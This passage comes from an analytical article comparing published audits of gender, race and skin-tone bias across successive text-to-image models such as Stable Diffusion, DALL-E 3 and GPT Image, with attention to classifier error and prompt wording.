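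People disagree about race too. Two members of Mucher and colleagues' team labeled 300 generated portraits as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other, and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.786. Their kappa with Google's Gemini model averaged 0.715. Agreement was worst for the Hispanic category, which Gemini often chose for people the humans labeled White.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports much better agreement. For 1,832 faces generated from prompts that named the group, such as "a group of three Black women", kappa between each pair of FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace was between 0.85 and 1.00. A likely reason is that models generate faces that are easy to classify when the prompt names the group. Audits of under-specified prompts, such as "a poor person", have to label faces that can be more ambiguous.

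Gender labels are more reliable, but their error rates differ between men and women. Lyu and colleagues hand-labeled 6,000 images from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and another open model, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, and compared their labels with those of seven automatic detectors. FairFace correctly identified 98.7% of the men but only 88.3% of the women. Face++ correctly identified 98.1% of the men and 77.1% of the women.

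Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If w is the true share of women, and a_w and a_m are the classifier's accuracy on women and men, then on average:

measured share of women = w · a_w + (1 − w) · (1 − a_m)

Given their accuracy, FairFace would label 45% of the people in a perfectly balanced set of pictures as women, and Face++ would label only 39% as women. Zhou and colleagues used Face++ when they found that 23% of the workers in Midjourney's pictures were women. If Face++ made errors at the same rates on those pictures, the true share was about 28%, still far below women's 46.8% share of the workforce.

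Teo and colleagues showed that even a classifier with about 97% accuracy misstated one group's share by 5% of its true value. Some of the improvements earlier researchers reported for their own fixes were smaller than that error. The formula can also be inverted to correct a measurement, which in this case cut the error to 0.6%.

Much of this error cancels when an auditor compares two versions with the same classifier. With FairFace's accuracy, a real rise of ten points in women's share would appear as 8.7 points. But this holds only if the classifier is equally accurate on both versions, and it may not be. Face++, for example, could not label any of the images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

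A detector can also mismeasure bias by discarding images. One variant of CLIP kept only images whose gender it judged at least 90% certain. It labeled 98% of those correctly, but it discarded 81% of the usable images and overstated Dreamlike's bias by 27%. It ranked Dreamlike as the second most biased of the three models, while hand-made labels showed it was the least biased. A detector that labels every image has the opposite problem, because human annotators could not determine a gender in 12.5% of the images, for example when no face was visible or there was more than one person.

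Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels on 50 of their own images, and one of the two agreed with 48 of the labels. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

Nearly all of these gender labels are binary, so the audits have no category for non-binary people. Wu and colleagues used only male and female because they considered other genders hard to identify from appearance, and the detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested support only those two. If a new version produced more androgynous people, the classifier would assign them to one of the two groups or the researchers would discard them as unclear, so the results would not show the change.

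### Skin tone as an alternative to race

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of race. Nizam and Davis argue that skin tone is visible in the picture, while racial categories vary between societies. Software selects the skin pixels, averages or clusters their colours, and finds the closest step on a scale. The six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, distinguishes light skin more finely than dark. The newer Monk scale has ten steps and covers dark skin better.

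Wu and colleagues rejected skin colour because lighting changes it, people of the same race differ widely in it, and it reduces race to a single dimension. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted the apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Balestrio corrected the colours using the background of each image, but many of the women had blush on their cheeks, which still made their measured skin darker. A version that drew the same people with warmer light or more make-up could therefore seem more diverse than the one before it.

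Skin tone can still show differences that race labels miss, because two models could draw equal numbers of Black people but differ in how dark they make their skin. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the skin of people whom Mucher and colleagues' classifier labeled Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 in Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

### What to hold fixed

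Both versions have to be given prompts that match word for word. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) tested Midjourney on 67 occupations and found that it drew men in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and in 65.7% when the prompt described the role. Balestrio generated 400 pictures with GPT Image 1.5 for each of four phrases that seem interchangeable. Men made up 99.2% of the pictures for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone". The share over all four phrases was 70.6%, but without "someone" it would have been 85%.

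A single phrase is a poor basis for comparing two versions, even if both get the same one, because results can depend on the wording. Gupta and Brown measured this sensitivity by using five templates per job and calculating the standard deviation of men's share across them. The sensitivity was higher in the later versions of Stable Diffusion than in 1.5.

They also used the same 20 seeds for every version. This makes the test repeatable, but it doesn't produce matched pairs, because each network turns the same noise into a different picture. The number of pictures matters more. With 100 pictures per job from each version, the share of men may have to differ by about 14 percentage points between versions before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Closed products often don't let users set a seed, so auditors have to rely on large samples.

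Each version should generate images at its native resolution, even if that means using different settings. The auditor can then shrink all the images to one size before labelling them. Gupta and Brown generated all their Stable Diffusion images at 512 by 512 pixels, which is the native size of version 1.5 and the 2.1 model they used, but Stability AI designed XL and 3 Medium for 1,024 by 1,024. At half the intended width and height, a model may crop or distort people, which could affect both the generated face and the classifier's label.

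Prompt rewriting should be on for both versions or off for both. If only the newer version comes with software that adds words such as "diverse" to prompts (an example from Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*), an auditor can't tell whether a difference in the pictures comes from that software or from the model. An auditor can turn rewriting off to test whether retraining changed the model, or leave it on to test whether users now get different pictures. Some companies offer no way to turn it off, so an auditor can compare only their products, not the underlying models.

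## Did Stable Diffusion become less stereotyped?

Stable Diffusion did not become steadily less stereotyped. In the two main comparisons of how successive versions draw people at work, Stable Diffusion XL (2023) was more lopsided by gender than version 1.5 (2022). Only one of the two included 3 Medium (2024), and it found that gender balance partly recovered, mostly in jobs that women usually hold. When asked for a poor person, all the versions tested drew almost no white people, but the non-white group they drew most often varied by version. A study of 103 models called general-purpose models progressively less biased, but it scored pictures of objects.

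### Ten jobs and ten descriptions

Wu and colleagues compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL on ten jobs and ten descriptions such as "emotional person", generating 50 pictures per prompt with each version. The table gives each version's average deviations from equal shares, where 0 is perfect balance.

| Average deviation | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, jobs | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.490 | 0.5 |
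| Gender, descriptions | 0.391 | 0.357 | 0.411 | 0.5 |
| Race, jobs | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.278 |
| Race, descriptions | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.278 |

The average gender score for jobs rose with each version and ended close to its maximum. Cooks account for about three-fifths of the rise. Men made up 55% of the cooks in version 1.5, 72% in 2.1 and 100% in XL. Without cooks, the average rises less than half as much, from 0.458 to 0.483 to 0.489, and most of that rise came between 1.5 and 2.1.

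The other jobs had little room to get worse. In version 1.5, at least 95% of the people in seven of the ten jobs already had the same apparent gender. The number of jobs showing only one gender rose from two to seven to eight, but this count exaggerates small changes, because four of the jobs that showed both genders in version 1.5 had only one exception in 50 pictures. The share of men among software developers fell from 98% in version 1.5 to 92% in XL. The results are better evidence that XL failed to improve than that it became much worse.

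Studies disagree about the change from version 1.5 to 2.1, probably because it was small. Gupta and Brown found almost identical shares of men in the two versions. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports a slight improvement on 11 jobs. It compares pictures from a neutral job prompt with pictures from prompts that specify a man or a woman. The neutral pictures' average association with the male pictures fell from 0.56 to 0.52, and their association with the female pictures rose from 0.44 to 0.48. Luccioni and colleagues, however, had found fewer women in version 2 than in 1.4.

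For personal descriptions, the share of women showed no trend across versions, but it varied widely for some descriptions. Women made up 87% of the pictures of an "emotional person" in version 1.5, about 19% in 2.1 and 66% in XL. For an "exotic person", the share went from 73% to 49% to 98%. A "person cleaning" was a woman at least 98% of the time in every version.

The table of descriptions contains a misprint. It lists a gender deviation of 0.237 for "person stealing" in XL, but the same row lists 91.9% men, which makes the deviation 0.419. The average of 0.411 is consistent with the higher figure, so the misprint does not affect the comparison.

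### Which groups the models draw as poor or criminal

The average race scores hardly moved, but they don't show which groups the models drew. The largest group for each prompt shows more of what changed:

| Prompt | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | Black, 46.8% | Black, 57.1% | Asian, 70.5% |
| Illegal person | Latino, 89.6% | Black, 62.8% | Asian, 67.3% |
| Terrorist | Middle Eastern, 82.0% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% |
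| Thug | Black, 98.0% | Black, 79.5% | Black, 86.0% |
| Person stealing | Black, 70.5% | Black, 38.7% | Black, 42.5% |
| Taxi driver | White, 30.2% | Latino, 31.0% | Asian, 68.1% |
| Housekeeper | Asian, 66.0% | White, 87.0% | Asian, 73.5% |

The "terrorist", "thug" and "person stealing" stereotypes weakened after version 1.5 but stayed attached to the same groups. In pictures of a poor person and an "illegal person", the largest group changed. The share of Asian people rose in XL from 25.5% of the poor people and none of the "illegal" people in version 1.5, far more than chance would produce with about 50 pictures. White people made up no more than about 2% of the pictures for either prompt in any version.

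Wu and colleagues also describe low-paid jobs as shifting towards Asian people in XL. The share of taxi drivers who looked Asian did rise, from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 68.1% in XL. Housekeepers fit the description less well, because most of them already looked Asian in version 1.5, though not in 2.1.

Race labels are unreliable, so measuring skin tone is a useful check. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) prompted the same three versions to depict people with each of 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, ethnic groups and poverty. They generated 50 pictures per prompt and asked for daylight and a neutral background to limit the effect of lighting. They then measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

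| Prompt | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| A person who is working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |
| Difference | 5.6 | 5.2 | 20.2 |

All three versions gave poor people darker skin than people in general, and the difference was almost four times as large in XL as in the earlier versions. This supports the finding that XL changed how it drew poverty. It fits less well with the finding that the people became Asian, because XL's average score of 38.1 for poor people is close to the 32.7 it averaged when the prompt asked for a Black person. However, the two studies used different wording, and dirt or shadow on the faces could also have lowered the score. There is therefore stronger evidence that XL links poverty with people who aren't white than that it links poverty with any one group.

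Wilson and colleagues conclude more broadly that newer versions associate stigma more strongly with dark skin, though their averages only weakly support this. Between version 1.5 and XL, average skin lightness across all the stigmatised identities fell from 66.5 to 57.5, but it fell almost as much for "a person" with no stigma mentioned. Most of the change was a general darkening, with poverty an exception.

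Audits had found that early versions defaulted to pale skin. XL defaulted to a medium tone instead, but its skin tones varied less. For the prompt "a person", the average colour difference between a picture and the mean of its set fell from 7.98 in version 1.5 to 4.79 in XL. Viewers can hardly tell two skin tones apart when they differ by less than about 5.

### Twenty jobs on four versions

Gupta and Brown added Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and doubled the number of jobs to 20, half historically held by men and half by women. For each job and version, they generated 20 pictures from each of five prompt wordings, which made 100 pictures per job and version and 8,000 in total. In the table, a negative workforce gap means the pictures show too few women compared with the workforce. The gap for the ten jobs historically held by men can be calculated from the other two gaps.

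| Measure | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's share of all pictures | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Average distance from 50%, by job | 28.9 points | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Workforce gap, all jobs | −27.1 points | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| Workforce gap, ten women's jobs | −41.1 points | −39.8 | −45.9 | −26.0 |
| Workforce gap, ten men's jobs | −13.1 points | −15.4 | −16.5 | −14.8 |
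| White share of all pictures | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

This study and the smaller one both found more men in XL than in version 1.5, though their different measures make the agreement less obvious. Pooling the ten jobs that Wu and colleagues tested gives a male share of 62% in version 1.5, 66% in 2.1 and 69% in XL.

The recovery in 3 Medium came almost entirely from the jobs historically held by women. Women were the majority in seven of those ten jobs, compared with two to four in the earlier versions. In the ten jobs historically held by men, women were still only about 5% of the people pictured, though they hold about 20% of those jobs on average. The share of pilots pictured as men rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98%, compared with 91% in the real workforce.

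As a result, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the closest of the four to the workforce figures, but within individual jobs it was no more balanced between men and women than version 1.5. The overall tilt towards men had weakened, while the sorting of men and women into different jobs had become stronger.

The size of the recovery also depends on which jobs the researchers chose. Teachers went from at least 76% men in XL to 45% in 3 Medium, and social workers from 80% to 45%. These two jobs account for about a third of the overall fall in men's share. Gupta and Brown found that every pair of versions except 1.5 and 2.1 differed by more than chance would explain, but their test treats all the pictures from a version as independent. Pictures of the same job tend to resemble one another, so 2,000 pictures of 20 jobs are weaker evidence about jobs in general than the test result suggests.

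The rise in the white share is weaker evidence. It rests on a single program, DeepFace, whose race labels had often conflicted with another classifier's in the smaller study. Gupta and Brown did not compare the racial shares with workforce figures and left a full analysis for later work. They also found that the share of people labeled Asian fell from 18.0% in version 1.5 to 13.3% in XL, so the shift towards Asian taxi drivers doesn't seem to be part of a general shift across jobs.

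### What the nurses reveal about the labels

In Gupta and Brown's results, men made up 35% of the nurses in version 1.5, 41% in 2.1, 40% in XL and 42% in 3 Medium. Wu and colleagues found no male nurses in the first three of these versions. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) labeled 500 pictures of nurses from XL by hand, and all of them showed women.

Image size doesn't fully explain these results. Gupta and Brown ran XL at half its default width and height, while Vandewiele and colleagues ran it at full size. But version 1.5 ran at its normal resolution, so reduced size can't explain the male nurses it produced. Reduced size also didn't push every newer model towards men, since 3 Medium ran at the same reduced size and produced fewer men than the others.

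Wording probably can't explain the difference either. Two of the five prompts, "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", are close to the wordings that produced only women elsewhere. If those two had also produced only women in XL, two-thirds of the nurses from the other three prompts would have had to be men.

The most likely explanation is that DeepFace labeled many female nurses as men. Gupta and Brown report detecting a face in every image, but they used a setting that makes DeepFace return a gender even when it finds no face. The 50 labels they checked by hand covered 20 jobs and would include only two or three nurses, so the check could easily miss a fault that affected one job. Distortion from the small image size may have made the mislabeling worse in XL.

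This casts doubt on their finding that men made up 57.6% of the people in historically female jobs. The comparison between versions is more reliable if DeepFace made similar mistakes in each, and the nurses' figures did stay almost the same between 2.1 and 3 Medium. But if DeepFace labelled women more accurately in 3 Medium's pictures, that would explain part of the apparent recovery.

### Male cleaners and female housekeepers

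The studies also seem to contradict each other about cleaning. Men made up 80% to 92% of the cleaners in the four versions Gupta and Brown tested, but women made up at least 98% of the housekeepers in all three versions Wu and colleagues tested.

The two words describe different jobs. Most American janitors are men, while most housekeeping cleaners are women. Three of the five prompts for "cleaner" also mentioned work or a workplace, which suggests an office building more than a home. "Person cleaning" describes an activity, which the models may associate mainly with housework.

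A model could therefore exaggerate both patterns by drawing nearly all janitors as men and nearly all housekeepers as women. Some of the cleaners counted as male may be mislabeled women, as is probably the case for the nurses. But even with perfect labels, a test could lead to opposite conclusions about who cleans, depending on the word used in the prompt.

### Less bias in pictures of objects

*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most favourable assessment of newer models. The researchers had 103 models, released between August 2022 and December 2024, each draw 100 random objects three times. They concluded that foundation (general-purpose) models were becoming less biased.

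Their definition of bias is much broader than a demographic stereotype. A program writes a caption for each picture, and the researchers compare the objects in the caption with those in the prompt. Three measurements follow:

- H, for hallucination, is the average mismatch between the requested and the captioned objects. If the prompt asks for an apple and the caption mentions an apple and a tree, one of the two objects matches and the mismatch is 0.5.
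- D measures how evenly the unrequested objects are spread. It is low when a few objects, such as trees, keep turning up.
- M is the share of pictures in which a second program fails to recognise the requested object.

The overall score combines them, with lower numbers meaning less bias:

B = −[ln D + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, D is 11.58, H is 0.494 and M is 0, so B is −1.768. None of these scores depends on the gender or race of people shown in a given job, so a model could draw every engineer as a man and still have an excellent score.

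Even on its own terms, the improvement in Stable Diffusion is uneven:

| Version | Hallucination (H) | Spread (D) | Overall score (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.562 | 11.73 | −1.636 |
| 2.1 | 0.535 | 11.80 | −1.692 |
| XL | 0.508 | 8.65 | −1.449 |
| 3.5 Large | 0.494 | 11.58 | −1.768 |
| 3.5 Medium | 0.505 | 14.05 | −1.939 |

Vice and colleagues say that hallucination and spread improved with each major upgrade, but they base this on versions 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5. XL is missing from that comparison because they had classed it as a "photo realism" model. XL's overall score was worse than those of 1.4 and 2.1. Spread was also slightly worse in 3.5 Large than in 2.1.

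The gain of 0.056 from 1.4 to 2.1 is too small to mean much. The 103 models include two copies of version 1.5, which should behave alike, yet their scores differ by 0.058. The fall in hallucination is more consistent, and it suggests that later versions follow prompts better by adding fewer things the user did not request. But a model can follow an under-specified prompt such as "a photo of a judge" perfectly and still show a man every time.

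### Version 3.5

Stability AI presented version 3.5 as more diverse when it released the first models in October 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, lists "diverse outputs" among their strengths, including different skin tones and features. The company said that users would get this without extensive prompting, according to Engadget's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows your prompts more closely*. According to the same article, 3 Medium had disappointed the company and its users with grotesquely distorted bodies, which is another reason to be careful with automatic labels for that version.

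Gupta and Brown did not test 3.5 because their hardware could not run it. The best evidence on gender comes from Vandewiele and colleagues, who compared XL with 3.5 Large on five hospital jobs. For each job, they used a plain portrait prompt and four variants that each added a word such as "corporate" or "beautiful", and generated 100 pictures from each prompt. They ran both models at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and labeled all the pictures by hand, which avoids the two main weaknesses of the larger study.

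| Men's share | XL | 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97% | 92% |
| Cardiologist | 93% | 92% |
| Hospital director | 82% | 85% |
| Paramedic | 63% | 67% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% |

The average over the five jobs was 67% in both versions. With the plain prompt alone, it was slightly higher in 3.5 Large, at 75% compared with 73% in XL. Overall, 3.5 Large drew a slightly smaller share of surgeons as men, but the plain prompt still produced 98 men and two women. The prompts did not force this result, since FLUX.1-dev, a Black Forest Labs model, drew women in 77% of its pictures of surgeons from the same prompts.

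These figures are evidence against a general recovery in gender balance after XL, but they do not rule out the recovery found in 3 Medium. That recovery was largest for teachers and social workers, and the hospital study includes neither job. Nursing is the only historically female job in the study, and both versions drew every nurse as a woman.

Vandewiele and colleagues did not measure race, so their study can't test the company's statement about skin tones. Mucher and colleagues tested the faster 3.5 Large Turbo but no earlier version of Stable Diffusion, so their results can't show a change either. The comparisons between versions used English prompts, and their results may not hold for other languages. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of several models including 3 Medium, found less gender bias in most job categories with German prompts than with English ones.

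A less stereotyped version would help only the people who switch to it. XL had the most likes and downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face of the 103 models that Vice and colleagues examined. Gupta and Brown use the term "deployment gap" for this kind of situation, in which many people keep using a version that is more biased than both its predecessor and its successor. Stability AI calls 3.5 its most powerful image model on its *Stable Diffusion 3.5* page, and The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* reports that the company is shifting its focus to commercial products.

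## Did DALL-E, its successors and Midjourney become less stereotyped?

In March 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of DALL-E 3 and its successor, 4o image generation. It gave both models under-specified prompts for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as "three construction workers". It generated 20 pictures per prompt and used automated labels for apparent gender, race and skin tone. As before, entropy runs from 0 (one category only) to 1 (an even mix).

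| Measure | DALL-E 3, one person | 4o, one person | DALL-E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White people | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
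| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

Entropy and the share of mixed prompts rose in every case, but race and skin tone changed much more than gender. In pictures of one person, the share of white people fell by 23 percentage points, while the share of men fell by only seven.

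Most of the racial change came from drawing more Black people. The share of East Asian people fell, and the combined share of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people in pictures of one person fell from 7% to 4%, although about half of the world's population lives in those parts of Asia. Measured against the world's population, the standard OpenAI chose for its 2022 fix, 4o image generation was better than DALL-E 3 for Black people but worse for Asian people. Fewer than 1% of the people drawn by either model had very dark skin, the darkest of OpenAI's four categories.

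The gender results still look like job stereotypes. With 4o image generation, 54% of the prompts for one person produced 20 pictures of the same gender. Since the average entropy across all these prompts was 0.27, the other 46% must have averaged about 0.59, which is roughly a split of 17 to 3, compared with 18 to 2 for DALL-E 3's mixed prompts.

Gender also depended on the prompt more than race did. Across all of 4o's single-person pictures, entropy is 0.74 for gender and 0.53 for race. OpenAI's own figures, which seem to be averages by prompt, are 36% of the pooled value for gender and 67% for race. If they are averages by prompt, race varied mostly between pictures from the same prompt, while gender varied mostly from one prompt to another, as it would if the model drew most jobs with a single gender.

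Pictures of groups were much more balanced. An entropy of 0.95 corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37, so few of the group prompts can have been very lopsided. One likely reason is that OpenAI chose to portray groups more diversely when a prompt doesn't specify who is in them, as its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains. The 100% figures for mixed prompts are weaker evidence of balance, because 20 pictures of three people contain about 60 faces, and a second gender or race has to appear only once for a prompt to count as mixed.

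OpenAI wrote the prompts and graded its own models, and its section on bias doesn't state how many prompts it used or how often its labels were wrong. But a 23-point fall in the white share is too large to blame on labelling errors, unless those errors differed greatly between the two models. It is less clear that retraining caused the fall, because a chat model operated DALL-E 3 as a separate tool during the test, so OpenAI was comparing two products rather than just two image models.

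### Is DALL-E 3 mostly male or mostly female?

OpenAI's 2023 card seems to contradict these figures. OpenAI reported there that the people in DALL-E 3's images tended by default to look white, young and female, while the 2025 tests found that 86% were men.

The two documents describe different sets of prompts. The description in the 2023 card draws on an early trial in which a small number of users typed whatever they liked. Some of their prompts may have named or implied a woman, and the card doesn't separate those from under-specified ones. The 2025 figures come from a fixed set of under-specified prompts that included jobs. A model can draw mostly women in the portraits users request and still draw mostly men when the prompt is "a doctor".

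After the trial, OpenAI also adjusted ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to describe more diverse people, so the system it tested in 2025 differed from the one its first users tried. The 2023 card gives no percentages, so it is impossible to tell how large the difference was.

Outside researchers have found very different gender balances in DALL-E 3. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, used OpenAI's API to generate 50 pictures for each of 30 professions. Women outnumbered men in 28 of the professions. The API automatically rewrote every prompt, and in one case "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic.

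The table lists these results with others for the same model. The figure for medical professionals comes from a Charles Sturt University study that Hammad and Sowah cite. The figure for "person" comes from an audit by researchers at the University of Würzburg.

| Prompts given to DALL-E 3 | How the testers reached it | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One person, such as "a doctor" (OpenAI) | Chat model | 14% |
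| Medical professionals (Charles Sturt University) | Not stated | 29.7% |
| "Color portrait photograph of a person" (Würzburg) | Microsoft Bing | 48.4% |
| Pilot (Hammad and Sowah) | API | 73% |
| Chief executive (Hammad and Sowah) | API | 78% |
| Surgeon (Hammad and Sowah) | API | 82% |

The prompts "a doctor" and "a surgeon" are different but similar, which makes the contrast striking. The most likely cause is the software around the model. According to the 2023 card, the API and ChatGPT sometimes had different safeguards, so their results could differ. The gap between these tests of DALL-E 3 is several times larger than the seven-point gap that OpenAI found between DALL-E 3 and its successor.

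Whether the API's pictures were an improvement depends on whether they are compared with gender parity or with the actual workforce. Women made up 73% of the pilots, 23 points from parity, while a model that drew only men would be 50 points away. But Hammad and Sowah cite a survey in which women make up 5.8% of airline pilots. Compared with that figure, DALL-E 3 was off by 67 points, while an all-male model would be off by about six.

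DALL-E 3's pictures were also less stereotyped than their lopsided totals suggest. Its API tilted towards women in general, with little sign of the usual split between nurses and surgeons. Hammad and Sowah's averages across their four models imply that women made up about 84% of its nurses, nearly the same as the 82% for surgeons. In the same test, Stable Diffusion XL drew only women as nurses and almost only men as surgeons.

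There is less evidence about the change from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, because none of these studies gave both versions the same prompts. The available figures show no progress in how often Black people appear. Zhou and colleagues found that Black people made up 2% of the workers DALL-E 2 drew, and OpenAI's figure for DALL-E 3 is 0% in pictures of one person and 3% in groups.

### GPT Image 1 in outside tests

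OpenAI sells 4o image generation to programmers under the name GPT Image 1. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested it and 12 other commercial image generators in July 2025. Contreras works at Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and judged the pictures. A human rater agreed with the software on 135 of 140 pictures.

The 75 prompts described people at work without stating their gender. They covered 25 jobs that men usually hold, 25 that women usually hold and 25 not strongly associated with either. Each model generated one image per prompt. The figures below compare GPT Image 1 with the average of all 13 models and with US workforce statistics, which Contreras collected by asking four language models to look them up.

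| Men's share | GPT Image 1 | All 13 models | US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs usually held by men | 96% | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Jobs usually held by women | 16% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Other jobs | 88% | 68.3% | 49.8% |

GPT Image 1 came close to the workforce's gender split in jobs women usually hold, but it exaggerated men's majority in jobs men usually hold. Its largest error was in jobs not strongly associated with either gender, where it drew men in 22 of 25 pictures. With so few pictures, the true share of men could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%, but even 69% is well above men's share of the workforce in those jobs.

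Contreras also calculated how much further from parity each model was than the workforce. If d_M is a model's distance from 50% men and d_L is the workforce's distance, the formula is:

amplification = (d_M ÷ d_L − 1) × 100

GPT Image 1's overall score of 25.6% is an average of its results in male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. The model was about 48% further from parity than the workforce in male-dominated jobs, but only about 3% further in female-dominated jobs. That score leaves out the other 25 jobs. A separate score that measures closeness to parity in all three sets of jobs ranked GPT Image 1 second from last, ahead of only Recraft V3.

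Amazon's Nova Canvas did best on that measure, with men in 64% of its pictures of male-dominated jobs and 37.5% of its pictures of female-dominated ones. Better results than GPT Image 1's were therefore possible with the technology of 2025.

Contreras did not test DALL-E 3, so the audit can't show directly whether OpenAI's models improved. Compared with Hammad and Sowah's results, however, it suggests that programmers who switched from DALL-E 3 to GPT Image 1 may have received more stereotyped pictures. Women made up 73% to 83% of the pilots, chief executives, surgeons and astronauts that DALL-E 3 generated through the API. Only one of GPT Image 1's 25 pictures of male-dominated jobs showed a woman. The two studies used different jobs and Contreras has not published all the prompts, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

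Gupta and Brown ran a small side test of GPT Image 1, generating 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Men made up 100% of the construction workers, 80% of the programmers, 70% of the firefighters, 65% of the cleaners and 35% of the nurses. These figures average 70%, although the text of their paper gives 68.5%. The four versions of Stable Diffusion averaged 84.5% men for the same jobs.

This is weak evidence that GPT Image 1 is less biased than Stable Diffusion. With 20 pictures per job, each share could be off by about 20 percentage points by chance. The researchers used one wording for GPT Image 1 and five for Stable Diffusion, and generated the two models' pictures at different sizes. They also used DeepFace, the program that probably mistook many of Stable Diffusion's female nurses for men, so the 35% figure for male nurses is doubtful too.

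### GPT Image 1.5 and the default person

Balestri's February 2026 audit tested OpenAI's next model (GPT Image 1.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The two models generated 3,200 pictures in total from four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic".

| Measure | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9% | 95.9% |
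| Black | 2.4% | 0% |
| Asian | 0.4% | 0% |
| Men | 70.6% | 6.3% |
| Average apparent age | 31.7 years | 26.5 years |

Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 had nearly the same racial default but opposite gender defaults. Gemini drew women at least 86% of the time for every phrase, while GPT Image 1.5's results depended heavily on the wording. Men made up 38.5% of the people in the two sets combined, a figure that hides this contrast.

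GPT Image 1.5's white share is 30 points higher than the 67% that OpenAI reported for 4o image generation. The new version may have reversed most of the earlier progress, but several differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

The prompts may explain the difference. OpenAI's set included jobs and moods, while Balestri's four phrases specified only that the subject was human. A model may produce varied images of doctors but much less varied images of "a person". OpenAI did not publish its results for individual prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether 4o image generation's output was equally uniform for the least detailed prompts.

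Results may also depend on how the model is accessed. Balestri accessed GPT Image 1.5 through Microsoft's Azure API. If ChatGPT's language model sometimes adds an ethnicity to a request, ChatGPT users would see more variety than API users, even with the same image model.

Labelling errors probably explain little of the gap. Balestri used DeepFace, whose race labels are unreliable, but also measured skin colour directly. Nearly 90% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's images had one of the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the darker types were almost absent.

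OpenAI reported mixed results for 85% of prompts with 4o image generation and 52% with DALL-E 3. If each picture GPT Image 1.5 makes from Balestri's prompts has a 96.9% chance of showing a white person, a set of 20 has about a 47% chance of including anyone else. That would put it slightly below DALL-E 3 on OpenAI's measure. Only a test that gives GPT Image 1.5 and DALL-E 3 the same prompts by the same route could show whether the newer model is worse.

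### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI called entropy and the frequency of mixed results "key metrics for measuring progress" towards a more representative model. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 links to the addendum but reports neither metric, nor any other demographic figures.

The main test in that card used 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break OpenAI's rules. The company counted how many such pictures the model made and how many its filters caught, and found that 99.1% of the attempts ended safely. The test doesn't measure stereotypes, because 20 pictures of white male judges would all count as safe under those rules.

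OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no demographic results either. Of its nine violation categories, hate is the closest to stereotyping, but it covers hateful pictures that someone deliberately requests. The filters let such a picture through for 0.36% of the prompts in that category, the same rate as for Images 2.0.

The 2.5 card compares the new models with Images 2.0 on rule-breaking content, using statistical tests and the same prompts for each model, so OpenAI has the means to compare versions. It may still measure demographic bias internally, and the lack of bias results in the two cards is not evidence that bias got worse. But outsiders cannot tell from the cards whether the improvement that OpenAI reported in 2025 continued.

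### Midjourney's "competent person"

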